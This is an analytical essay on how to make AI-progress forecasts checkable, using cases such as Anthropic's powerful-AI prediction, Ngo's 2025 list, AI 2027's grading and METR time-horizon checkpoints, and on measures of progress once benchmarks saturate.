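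Greenblatt's 6% estimate is a year old and rested mainly on the time-horizon trend. That trend implied about 16 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026, but one model had already reached 12 hours by February, which is a reason to think 6% was too low. However, Greenblatt also thought there might be a gap of one to four years between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI, and faster progress on software tasks doesn't rule out such a gap.

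Anthropic's later statements have been less precise about the date. Its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like the original prediction. In January 2026, Semafor reported Amodei's view that powerful AI could be two years away. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was likely if AI kept improving with computing power for "only a year or two longer", which allows for mid-2028. By August, Anthropic was telling visitors to its website to expect it "in the next few years". These statements are all consistent with early 2027, but they wouldn't be wrong if powerful AI hadn't arrived by then.

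### What if the companies slow down?

In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He called on companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that pacing was needed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AIs build their successors.

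If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, Anthropic may have misjudged the technology, or the companies may have held it back on purpose. The March 2025 prediction set no condition about the pace of development, so its defenders and critics could each pick the explanation they prefer.

It may even be hard to agree on whether a slowdown has happened. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. As he understands them, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too, and its business plan depends on recursive self-improvement. That term is also ambiguous. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen, while CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported in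 October that AI was not yet capable of it. Both could be right if Amodei meant partial automation of AI research and CBS News meant full automation.

A conditional forecast states in advance what would void it. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028, provided that no law or agreement among the leading companies stops them from training stronger models for more than three months before then. If one does, the forecast counts as neither right nor wrong.

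If a guess depends on a condition, the condition has to be narrow, or it can be used to excuse a wrong guess. AI Futures Project's condition is that development proceeds at full technical speed. Taken literally, that condition fails whenever a company delays a model for extra testing, so a critic could never be sure the guess was wrong.

Conditional forecasts are also less useful to someone who has to plan for whatever happens. The forecaster can fix this by adding two more numbers. Say there is a 30% chance of such a slowdown, and a 20% chance that the milestone arrives in time despite it. The overall chance is then

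0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

A reader who thinks a slowdown is more likely can change the 30% and keep the rest.

### Ninety percent of which code?

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline passed in September 2025. jessicata graded the prediction "False in the relevant sense", and the comments show why a deadline alone does little to make a prediction checkable.

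One commenter thought Amodei had probably meant lines of code, since that is the natural measure. jessicata replied that a worldwide count would be meaningless because a short script can generate any number of lines. jessicata thought code adopted by large technology companies would be a better measure, and expected AI's share of that to be below 90%. The commenter then noticed that Amodei had been talking about jobs, and suggested measuring "economically useful code". They also disagreed about which companies to look at. Anthropic's engineers have good reason to use their own product, but companies that write routine software may get a larger share of their code from AI.

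These choices can change whether a prediction counts as correct. Suppose a team adds 1,000 lines to its product in a week, 600 of them written by AI, and also has AI write 4,000 lines of single-use scripts. AI has then written 60% of the product code but 92% of all the code. Greenblatt had a similar impression of Anthropic in late 2025: AI was probably writing most of the code the company kept, and a larger share of the single-use scripts. Greenblatt thought the prediction had not come true, but called the situation "somewhat complicated".

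The second deadline passed in March 2026. Three months later, Amodei wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". "Most" could mean 55% or 99%, so although it sounds weaker than "essentially all", it doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

Even an exact figure for AI's share of the code would be a poor measure of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. Suppose typing code takes up 30% of an engineer's time, with the rest going to design, review, testing and meetings. If AI takes over 90% of the typing and nothing else changes, the engineer needs 73% of the former time, for an uplift of 1 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.37. Raising AI's share to 100% only increases this to about 1.43. The uplift is smaller if the engineer has to spend longer checking the AI's code, and larger if AI also helps with design or testing.

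The 30% is invented, but the answer is about right. Redwood Research cites results in which Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude sped them up by 20% to 40%, when AI was already writing a fairly large share of their code. Even if the prediction that AI would write "90 percent of the code" had come true, anyone who took it to mean that one engineer would do the work of ten would have been far off.

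A checkable version might have been "In September 2025, AI will generate at least 90% of the lines that Anthropic's engineers add to the company's products, by the company's own published count." The share of lines would still have been a poor measure of productivity, but people could have settled the argument over whether the guess was true.

### Richard Ngo's list for 2025

In spring 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made ten predictions about what neural networks would be able to do by the end of 2025. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) gave each a probability of more than 50% and named four kinds of work at which the best humans would still be better. Ngo relied on intuition, informed by an earlier idea similar to the time horizon. Ngo called a system a "one-hour AGI" if it beat most human experts at most mental tasks when the experts had an hour.

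The list has a firm date and predicts what AI will be unable to do as well as how it will advance, which are both strengths. Another strength is that Ngo disclosed cutting the predicted length of a film that AI could make from 20 minutes to five.

Ngo's deadline, the end of 2025, was about 2.75 years after the list, but Ngo expected most of the items within about two years. The extra nine months allowed for other people's stricter standards. This margin makes the predictions harder to dispute, but the deadline then combines Ngo's view of AI progress with a view of how strictly others will judge it. Anyone who took the end of 2025 as Ngo's median would have been wrong by most of a year. Ngo avoided misleading people by giving both figures.

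The table below shows how some of the items had turned out by the end of 2025. Two rows use the judgement of Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and, at the start of 2026, listed what she was fairly sure AI could not yet do.

| Ngo's prediction | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI generates coherent 5-minute films | Cotra thought AI could not turn a one-paragraph prompt into a reasonably coherent 4-minute video | Missed, unless a person may assemble the film from shorter clips |
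| AI designs, codes and distributes whole apps, though not the most complex | Coding agents could build simple apps and put them online | Probably right |
| AI beats any human at any computer task a typical white-collar worker can do in 10 minutes | The best 50% time horizon METR had reported was 4 hours 49 minutes, but only for software tasks | Unclear |
| The best humans are still better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days | The same time horizon was less than one working day | Right |
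| The best humans are still better at scientific breakthroughs | Cotra thought AI could not write a paper from scratch for a top mathematics or computer science journal | Right |

This is a decent record for guesses made so far ahead, though someone else could grade it differently. The item about 10-minute tasks is the worst drafted. Because it covers "any" task, a single failure at something a clerk can do would refute it, however well AI did on average. One reader asked whether "any human" meant every human or one chosen at random. Ngo had explained only that, for the item about writing plans, AI had to beat any individual across a wide range of fields, but not the best specialist in each.

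Ngo's prediction of "publishable 50k-word books" has the weakness seen with Racter, since publishers will sometimes print a book because a machine wrote it. The prediction that 5% of American adults would report several romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot is much clearer, since a survey could settle it if a pollster asks that question.

Another reader asked whether Ngo gave more than 50% to each item or to the whole list coming true. If each of the ten items has a 60% chance, independently of the others, Ngo should expect six to come true, but the chance that all ten will is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Even on the natural reading, that each item has its own chance, "more than 50%" could mean 51% or 95%. So a score of seven out of ten could show that Ngo was too cautious or too confident, depending on which Ngo meant.

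One commenter turned the items into questions on a prediction market, where people bet on the outcomes. Someone has to write the rules for such a market and decide which outcome occurred, so this also gave the items a judge, which they had lacked.

### Two ways to word a prediction

The roboticist Rodney Brooks defined the wording of the dates in predictions he published on 1 January 2018. "No earlier than 2030" means the event won't happen before 2030, and "by 2030" means it will have happened by then. "Not in my lifetime" means not before 1 January 2050, just after Brooks turns 95. He sometimes gives both an earliest and a latest date for an event. He reviews the predictions publicly every January.

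A prediction that an event will happen "no earlier than 2030" can fail on any day before 2030, but it stays correct however late the event happens, even if it never does. "By 2030" allows the event to happen arbitrarily early and can fail only at the deadline. Giving both an earliest and a latest date is a much stronger commitment, because the forecaster can then be wrong in either direction.

Brooks's wording leaves out the probability, and it doesn't make a vague milestone easier to check. One of the predictions is that a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog will arrive no earlier than 2048. The year is clear, but people could disagree about whether a particular robot fits that description.

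Cotra focused on defining the milestone she was predicting, the full or nearly full automation of AI research. Under her test, AI research counts as automated on a given date if dismissing all technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She gave this a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026.

This test avoids a problem with counting lines of code. An AI might write 99% of a company's code and still depend on a few people to choose the experiments. Dismissing those people would nearly stop progress, so the company would fail the test.

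No company is going to run this test, so a judge would have to estimate what would happen, and the people best placed to do so work for the company. Cotra admits that the 25% threshold is arbitrary. The test also needs a time limit, because AIs might manage for a month on plans that people left behind and then get stuck. A company could try a smaller version of the test. It would give one project to AIs alone and a similar one to its usual staff and AIs, with the same computing power, and compare the results after six months.

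A forecaster could combine Cotra's milestone with Brooks's pair of dates and give a probability for each date, such as a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before the first and a 90% chance that it arrives by the second. The dates would then be the 10th and 90th percentiles of an ordinary forecast, stated in words that are harder to misread.

### Rewriting the 40-hour guess

With all six parts, the guess from March 2025 might have looked like this:

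> There is a 50% chance that by 30 September 2027 at least one AI will complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person new to the project 40 hours. The AI must work without human help and cost no more than the person's pay. METR's published 50% time horizon will determine whether the guess was right. If METR has no reliable figure, a colleague named here will decide by the end of 2027, using public evidence. The guess is void if, before the deadline, a law or an agreement among the leading companies stops them from training stronger models for more than three months.

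The 50% probability makes September 2027 the forecaster's median, which the original guess left unclear. The cost limit follows Cotra, who lets an AI spend about what a person would be paid for the same task. Without this limit, the million-dollar attempts would count. The guess includes the colleague because METR's figures are unreliable above 16 hours and may never be reliable enough to settle a question about 40 hours.

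A forecaster using a template still has to decide whether a system that a company keeps secret should count. If the guess requires public evidence, it could be judged wrong even though the AI exists. Counting secret systems would require a judge with access to the companies, and the forecaster would probably have to wait longer for an answer.

Anyone who adds these details in December 2026 is making a new guess, with 21 more months of evidence. They should date the new guess and leave the original wording where people can find it.

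## How can a guess be tested before its date arrives?

The 40-hour guess runs until September 2027, but a forecaster can test it sooner. AIs that could handle one-hour tasks in March 2025 are unlikely to reach 40-hour tasks suddenly, so the guess also implies values for the months in between. Each of these values is a checkpoint, which the forecaster can compare with what has happened.

### From a date to a path

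Checkpoints are easiest to calculate for a quantity that doubles at a steady rate, as the time horizon roughly has. The formula is

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present value)

Going from 1 hour to 40 hours takes about 5.3 doublings (log₂ 40). Five doublings give 32 hours, and about a third of another gives 40.

A forecaster with a doubling time in mind can use the formula to get a date. The long-run trend that Kwa and colleagues measured, one doubling every 207 days, puts the milestone around March 2028, while a doubling time of 3.5 months puts it around October 2026.

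A forecaster who started with a date can use the formula in reverse to find the doubling time it implies. A guess of "within 2.5 years", made in March 2025, allows 30 months for 5.3 doublings, or one every 5.6 months. Anyone who made that guess was predicting faster growth than the long-run trend, perhaps without noticing. They could have checked that same day whether they had a reason to expect it.

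The doubling time then gives a checkpoint for every month. By February 2026, 11 months in, the horizon should have doubled almost twice and reached about 4 hours. It should be about 13 hours by December 2026 and 19 by March 2027.

This treats every doubling as equally hard, which isn't quite true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that AIs have almost as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. So going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling, so a path that starts at one hour mostly avoids the problem. But a forecaster who used a doubling time from the period when horizons rose from 3 minutes to 30 would set the later checkpoints too high.

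### Comparing the path with METR's estimates

The pace multiplier is actual progress divided by the progress the guess implied. A value of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 2 means it is twice as fast. For time horizons, progress is measured in doublings, not hours. The table uses METR's estimates on version 1.1 of its task suite, as Lee gave them in April 2026.

| AI | Released | Horizon the guess implied | METR's estimate | Pace multiplier |
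|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.8 hours | 3 hours | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 3.0 hours | 6 hours | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.9 hours | 12 hours | 1.8 |

In the last row, the increase from 1 hour to 12 is 3.6 doublings. The guess implied 1.95 by then, so the pace multiplier is 1.8. If that pace continues, the milestone will arrive after about 16 months instead of the planned 30, around July 2026. The forecaster could also express the lead in months. The guessed path reaches 12 hours around the end of November 2026, so Opus 4.6 was roughly nine months early.

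The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the suite had only 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few tasks that it never solved, its limit was hard to estimate. Many of the completion times for long tasks were also estimates, because METR had not timed anyone doing them.

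If the true horizon was 5.3 hours, the pace multiplier is only 1.2 and the milestone arrives in spring 2027. If it was 66 hours, the multiplier is 3.1 and AI had already passed the milestone. The forecaster couldn't tell from this one reading whether the milestone was a year away or already past. But progress was very likely faster than the guess implied, because even 5.3 hours is above the checkpoint of 3.9 and the two earlier models were also ahead.

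The forecaster also has to stick to one version of the test. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, using version 1.0 of the suite. Lee's figure of 3 hours comes from the larger version 1.1, so the estimate rose by almost a third without any change in the model. The starting value of one hour in March 2025 also comes from version 1.0. If that value needs the same increase, the multiplier for Opus 4.6 falls only from 1.84 to 1.77, but GPT-5's falls from 1.8 to about 1.45. Early readings are more sensitive to such revisions because there has been less progress to measure. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so it helps to note the date of every figure.

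### Has AI reached the 40-hour milestone?

On tasks like METR's, it probably has, but version 1.1 of the suite can't confirm this. That version already had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do when METR (2026) announced it in January. In May, METR added the warning about readings above 16 hours, along with a result for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR has since added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But comparing results from the new tasks with this path would require knowing what the starting value would have been on them.

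The indirect evidence points the same way. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and has since doubled every 5.6 months, as the guess implied, it reaches 40 hours in December 2026. Starting from 5.3 hours with a doubling time of 3.5 months gives the same month. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam cites this estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* alongside charts for 80% success. If Todd's figure is also for 80% success, the 50% horizon is well above 40 hours. Cotra guessed in March that the 50% horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

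Results from work inside an AI company are very different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 35% of the research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents that fail at most tasks of that length are nowhere near completing half of the 40-hour ones. The original guess referred only to "software tasks", so a critic could reasonably use OpenAI's figures to argue that it hasn't come true. The rewritten version names METR's horizon and has probably come true, about nine months early.

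### AI 2027 as a path

The April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* is a guess that comes with its whole path written out. Along the way it gives figures for test scores, revenue, company valuations, computing power and how much AI speeds up research. A footnote in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes how the group uses it:

1. Write a detailed, concrete account of how you think the future will go.
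2. Wait a while.
3. Check whether events are roughly on track or going in a different direction entirely. If they are on track, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
4. Make the rest of the forecast correspondingly faster or slower.

The check on direction in step 3 matters because a pace multiplier means little if events are not following the scenario. In February 2026 the group judged that most of its descriptions of 2025 had held up. Coding agents had become popular, while agents sold as personal assistants had struggled to find users. One clear error was the leading company's lead over its rivals, which the scenario put at three to nine months and the group now thought was two months at most.

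On the measures with numbers, it estimated that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. These were the main items:

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
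| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising through 2025 | Behind |
| Computing power | Fast growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run |

The test score fell furthest short of the scenario's predictions. It started at 72%, so AIs made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and it took six months to reach a level that the scenario predicted it would reach in two.

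AI's speed-up of research was behind the forecast for a different reason. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so its new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start. A forecaster can miss a checkpoint by misjudging either the starting point or the rate of growth.

The overall figure depends on how the forecaster averages. Of the 15 predictions the group had graded, 7 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The group preferred to average within each category first, which gave 58% to 66%, because it thinks the main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. That reason is sensible, but it would be more convincing if the group had published the weights with the scenario.

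Step 4 is to divide the time the scenario allowed by the pace. The scenario has AI taking over all coding early in 2027, about 21 months after publication, and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, 21 months become 32, which moves the first event to about December 2027 and the second to mid-2029. This assumes the pace stays the same. The group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in later years, and its model gave mid-2028 to mid-2030 when it included that slowdown.

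The grade improved during 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note to the February post that put the pace at about 75% as of July. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70% to 90% in August.

### Which path did they register?

The February grading compared METR's 80% time horizon with two trajectories, both meant to represent *AI 2027*. The horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the slower trajectory and 0.66 times the pace of the faster one. The slower trajectory was a typical run of the April 2025 model among those in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The faster one was the curve on a graph that the group had circulated, which contained an error.

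Readers had been using the graph to judge the forecast. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter noted that the graph's curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, nearly ten times as long, and called this strong evidence against the forecast. That was a fair conclusion from the curve, but progress turned out to be on schedule when compared with the forecasting model's run.

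Both grades are honest, but the forecasters would have avoided the argument by publishing a short list of the dates and values to check alongside the scenario. The same ambiguity affects the forecast for the end of 2026. The April 2025 model implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, while the group's newer model, with settings chosen to match the speed of *AI 2027*, gives about a year.

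Even the lower checkpoint looks out of reach. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 4 hours. METR added that model in May, and reaching 120 hours by the end of December would take a doubling about every seven weeks. Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours is also well short of 120. This part of the scenario was on schedule at the start of 2026 but will probably finish the year behind. That can easily happen with a curve whose doublings keep getting faster, because most of the predicted growth comes late.

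Naam argues that the scenario's path is wrong by a factor of more than 100 for real work. He calculates that AIs can do research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. The forecasters were predicting results on METR's tidy tasks and had warned that real work might be different, so these figures don't test the path itself. But they do weaken the conclusion the forecasters drew from it. An AI has to cope with messy tasks to take over research, and if the gap between tidy and messy tasks is growing, as Naam argues, then being on schedule in METR's tests is weaker evidence of when that will happen.

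### How could AI be behind the scenario and five months ahead of it?

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that one measure, how much AI was speeding up AI progress, was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a level the scenario doesn't reach until about five months later.

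This figure is compatible with the 70% to 90% from August because the two measure different things. The August figure averages many measures of how far AI and the industry have come since April 2025, while the November figure is about how fast one company is moving now. Overall progress since April 2025 can be behind schedule even if that company is now moving faster than the schedule requires.

One calculation by Lifland and colleagues assumes that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May 2026, so much of the increase would have come too late to affect the summer's grades. The November figure also draws on models that Anthropic had not released, while the earlier grades relied largely on public test results and company finances.

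A 1.7-fold increase in the speed of all AI progress requires a larger increase in the speed of software research, because AI can speed up research on better methods but doesn't make new chips arrive any sooner. If half of progress comes from better software and half from more computing power, software research has to go 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast. In the scenario, software research was going 1.9 times as fast at the end of 2026.

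The five-month lead is much less certain than a benchmark score. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold, which could put Anthropic behind the scenario. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily. Naam cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

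The result also surprised the forecasters who announced it, because even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Either the model was badly wrong or the estimate of the speed-up is too high, and they mostly concluded that the model was wrong.

### A schedule built backward from March 2027

Some forecasters publish a date without saying what they expect to happen before it, as Anthropic did when it predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In a Redwood Research post explaining what this prediction meant, Greenblatt also tried to work out what the company would have to expect before then.

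Greenblatt borrowed the path from *AI 2027*, where AI reaches about this level in September 2027. In October 2025, Greenblatt judged that reality was about four months behind the scenario. That left 27 months of the story to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so each stage had to take roughly 60% as long. The result was a schedule for engineers inside an AI company:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AIs usually complete |
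|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AIs can do virtually all the work | Virtually all |

Greenblatt wanted checkpoints on which the two sides disagreed, since a test score that both expected would not help decide between them. Greenblatt's forecast for December 2026 was close to the schedule's description of March. It had engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AIs managing tasks nearly a day long. By the end of the year, the two forecasts were so far apart that even rough measurements should show which was more accurate.

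To check the task lengths, Greenblatt suggested halving METR's 50% horizon, because work inside a company is harder than METR's tasks. Half of Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 6 hours, so by this rule AI came close to the March checkpoint of one day. Judging by OpenAI's records, however, it missed the checkpoint by a wide margin. In March, the company's agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By October they completed 46% and 35%, still less than the schedule required in March, and by September the schedule required tasks that would take a person many months.

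The two checks don't cover quite the same thing, because Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's model and OpenAI counted many kinds of research tasks, some probably badly specified. But the gap is so large that half of METR's figure now looks much too high. Greenblatt had warned that the relationship might change.

The speed-up of engineers gives almost the opposite result. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an average coding speed-up of about 4 times, far above the schedule's 1.8 for March. By the autumn, staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). On those figures, Anthropic was well ahead of the September checkpoint of 5. Outside forecasters' estimates were much lower. Greenblatt privately put the speed-up of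 all research labour at 1.7 times, and in August Kokotajlo put the speed-up of coding at 2.

People tend to overrate tools they like, so the 12 is probably too high, but it may not be absurd. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that making engineers ten times faster would speed up AI progress only about 1.7-fold, because so much else would still hold it back. Lifland and colleagues calculated the same speed-up for Anthropic a year later.

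The December checkpoint is easier to judge, and AI has very probably missed it. OpenAI wrote in November that people were still central to its research, and its agents completed only a quarter of the tasks that involved writing code for running its models. METR found that researchers at Anthropic were still in control and used AI mainly as an assistant, although METR expected fully autonomous work to play a larger role soon.

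Missing the checkpoint counts against Anthropic's date but doesn't rule it out, because Greenblatt wrote the schedule and it assumes fairly smooth progress. Anthropic published no checkpoints of its own, so someone there who expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could say they never accepted Greenblatt's.

Greenblatt also wrote down in advance what would change the forecast. If, by June 2026, AIs were making engineers about three times as fast and usually completing tasks several weeks long, Greenblatt would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. Even if progress matched the schedule up to its halfway point, Greenblatt would still consider that date unlikely, because the hardest steps would remain.

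## What can progress be measured against once AI outgrows the tests?

The rewritten 40-hour guess relies on METR's time horizon, which already can't reliably measure tasks that long. The colleague named as a fallback judge still needs evidence to judge the guess.

A benchmark is saturated when AIs score so high that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of its mathematics test, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. A later model could gain at most 2.4 points, even if it were far better at mathematics.

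SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs that *AI 2027* used as a checkpoint, became unreliable for different reasons. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that it was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which could raise their scores, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which could lower them.

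A harder test can replace a saturated one, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* described this problem in 2025 and presented the time horizon as a welcome solution because it puts easy and hard tests on one scale.

### METR runs short of long tasks

METR can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only if the model fails enough tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few of the 19 longest tasks in METR's suite, so the interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

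Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the interval should widen like this. On an ordinary benchmark, the margin of error shrinks as a model approaches a perfect score, so the score looks most precise when it has stopped being informative.

The human completion times are also less reliable for long tasks. People had completed 148 of the 169 tasks in METR's original dataset, but only 5 of the 19 longest tasks in the newer suite, and METR guessed the times for the rest. Timing a 40-hour task means paying a skilled person for a week, and one person's time is an unreliable measure of difficulty. By July 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin could say only that the best AIs often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours (*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

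METR can fix these problems with enough money, and it has since added longer tasks. Cotra also raises a problem that money may not fix, which is that very long tasks may not be a distinct kind of task. A test of 10,000 school arithmetic problems would take one person about 83 hours, but it is really 10,000 half-minute tasks. Debugging one fault is a real one-hour task, since each step depends on the result of the one before. Most software projects that take months seem to be somewhere in between, since a team can divide them into pieces of a few weeks and work on the pieces in parallel.

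If projects can be divided cleanly into short tasks, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks could do projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a comparable jump in ability. Cotra doubts that it will work this well, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might take two months. But the possibility makes a guess such as "AI will do one-year tasks by 2029" hard to interpret. It could come true very soon after AIs master 80-hour tasks, or much later if the judge insists on a task that nobody can split.

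One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring how long a task takes a large team instead of one person. Counting the mentions of horses in *Anna Karenina* might take one reader ten hours, but 300 readers with a page or so each could do it in about a minute. For METR's existing tasks, a team and one person would take similar amounts of time, so the choice of measure didn't matter until recently.

### Combined indices

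The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from about 40 benchmarks. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, Epoch can add a hard new benchmark and retire an old one without starting a new scale.

Wiblin regards the ECI as the best single indicator of progress. It rose steadily from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI compared the index with three other measures in April 2026 and found that progress had accelerated on three of the four. It cautioned that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check, since most benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can mark.

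ECI scores are also hard to interpret. Nobody knows what score an AI would need to replace a software engineer, so a forecaster who predicts a score still has to say what it would mean. One rule of thumb equates five ECI points with a doubling of the 80% time horizon. But this converts the index back into the measure it was supposed to replace, and nobody can check whether the rule still holds for time horizons above 16 hours.

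### Revenue

Progress can also be measured by AI companies' revenue, which has no maximum, unlike a test score. Customers also have a reason not to pay for tools that don't work. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing 8-fold a year.

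Much of this apparent acceleration came from the faster-growing company making up more of the total revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Suppose one company has 80% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other has 20% and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, only because the faster-growing company's share has increased.

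Revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips, so it can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. Projections from short-term growth rates also quickly become absurd. Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized 8,400% over five and a half months, reaching a yearly rate of $47 billion in May. At that pace, it would match world GDP in early 2028.

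### Asking engineers and timing them

Coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up engineers, is closer to what most forecasters want to know. The easiest way to measure it is to ask engineers. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and about 3 times as fast.

The speed-up from AI can differ from the value it adds because people change what they work on. If AI lets an engineer build a chart in ten minutes instead of a day, the speed-up on that task is very large, but the engineer might not have made the chart without AI.

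METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people misjudged how much AI helped them. In a review, METR also criticized the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

Counting code avoids relying on opinions, but the amount of code can grow faster than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that AI must still have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

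A controlled trial should settle such arguments. Researchers randomly choose which tasks developers may use AI for and compare the times. In METR's first trial, in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. In February 2026, METR reported that developers returning from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. Newly recruited developers needed 4% less time, a speed-up of 1.04 times. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

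METR thinks these figures are too low. Developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part, since they would have had to do some of their work without it. Trials like this become less reliable as AI improves, because the people who benefit most opt out.

In the first half of 2026, estimates of how much AI sped up engineers ranged from 1.04 times in the trial to 4 times in Anthropic's April staff survey. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times for research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

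### A date from three numbers

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made coding uplift its preferred basis for forecasting the Automated Coder. It chose uplift over time horizons because nobody knew what horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

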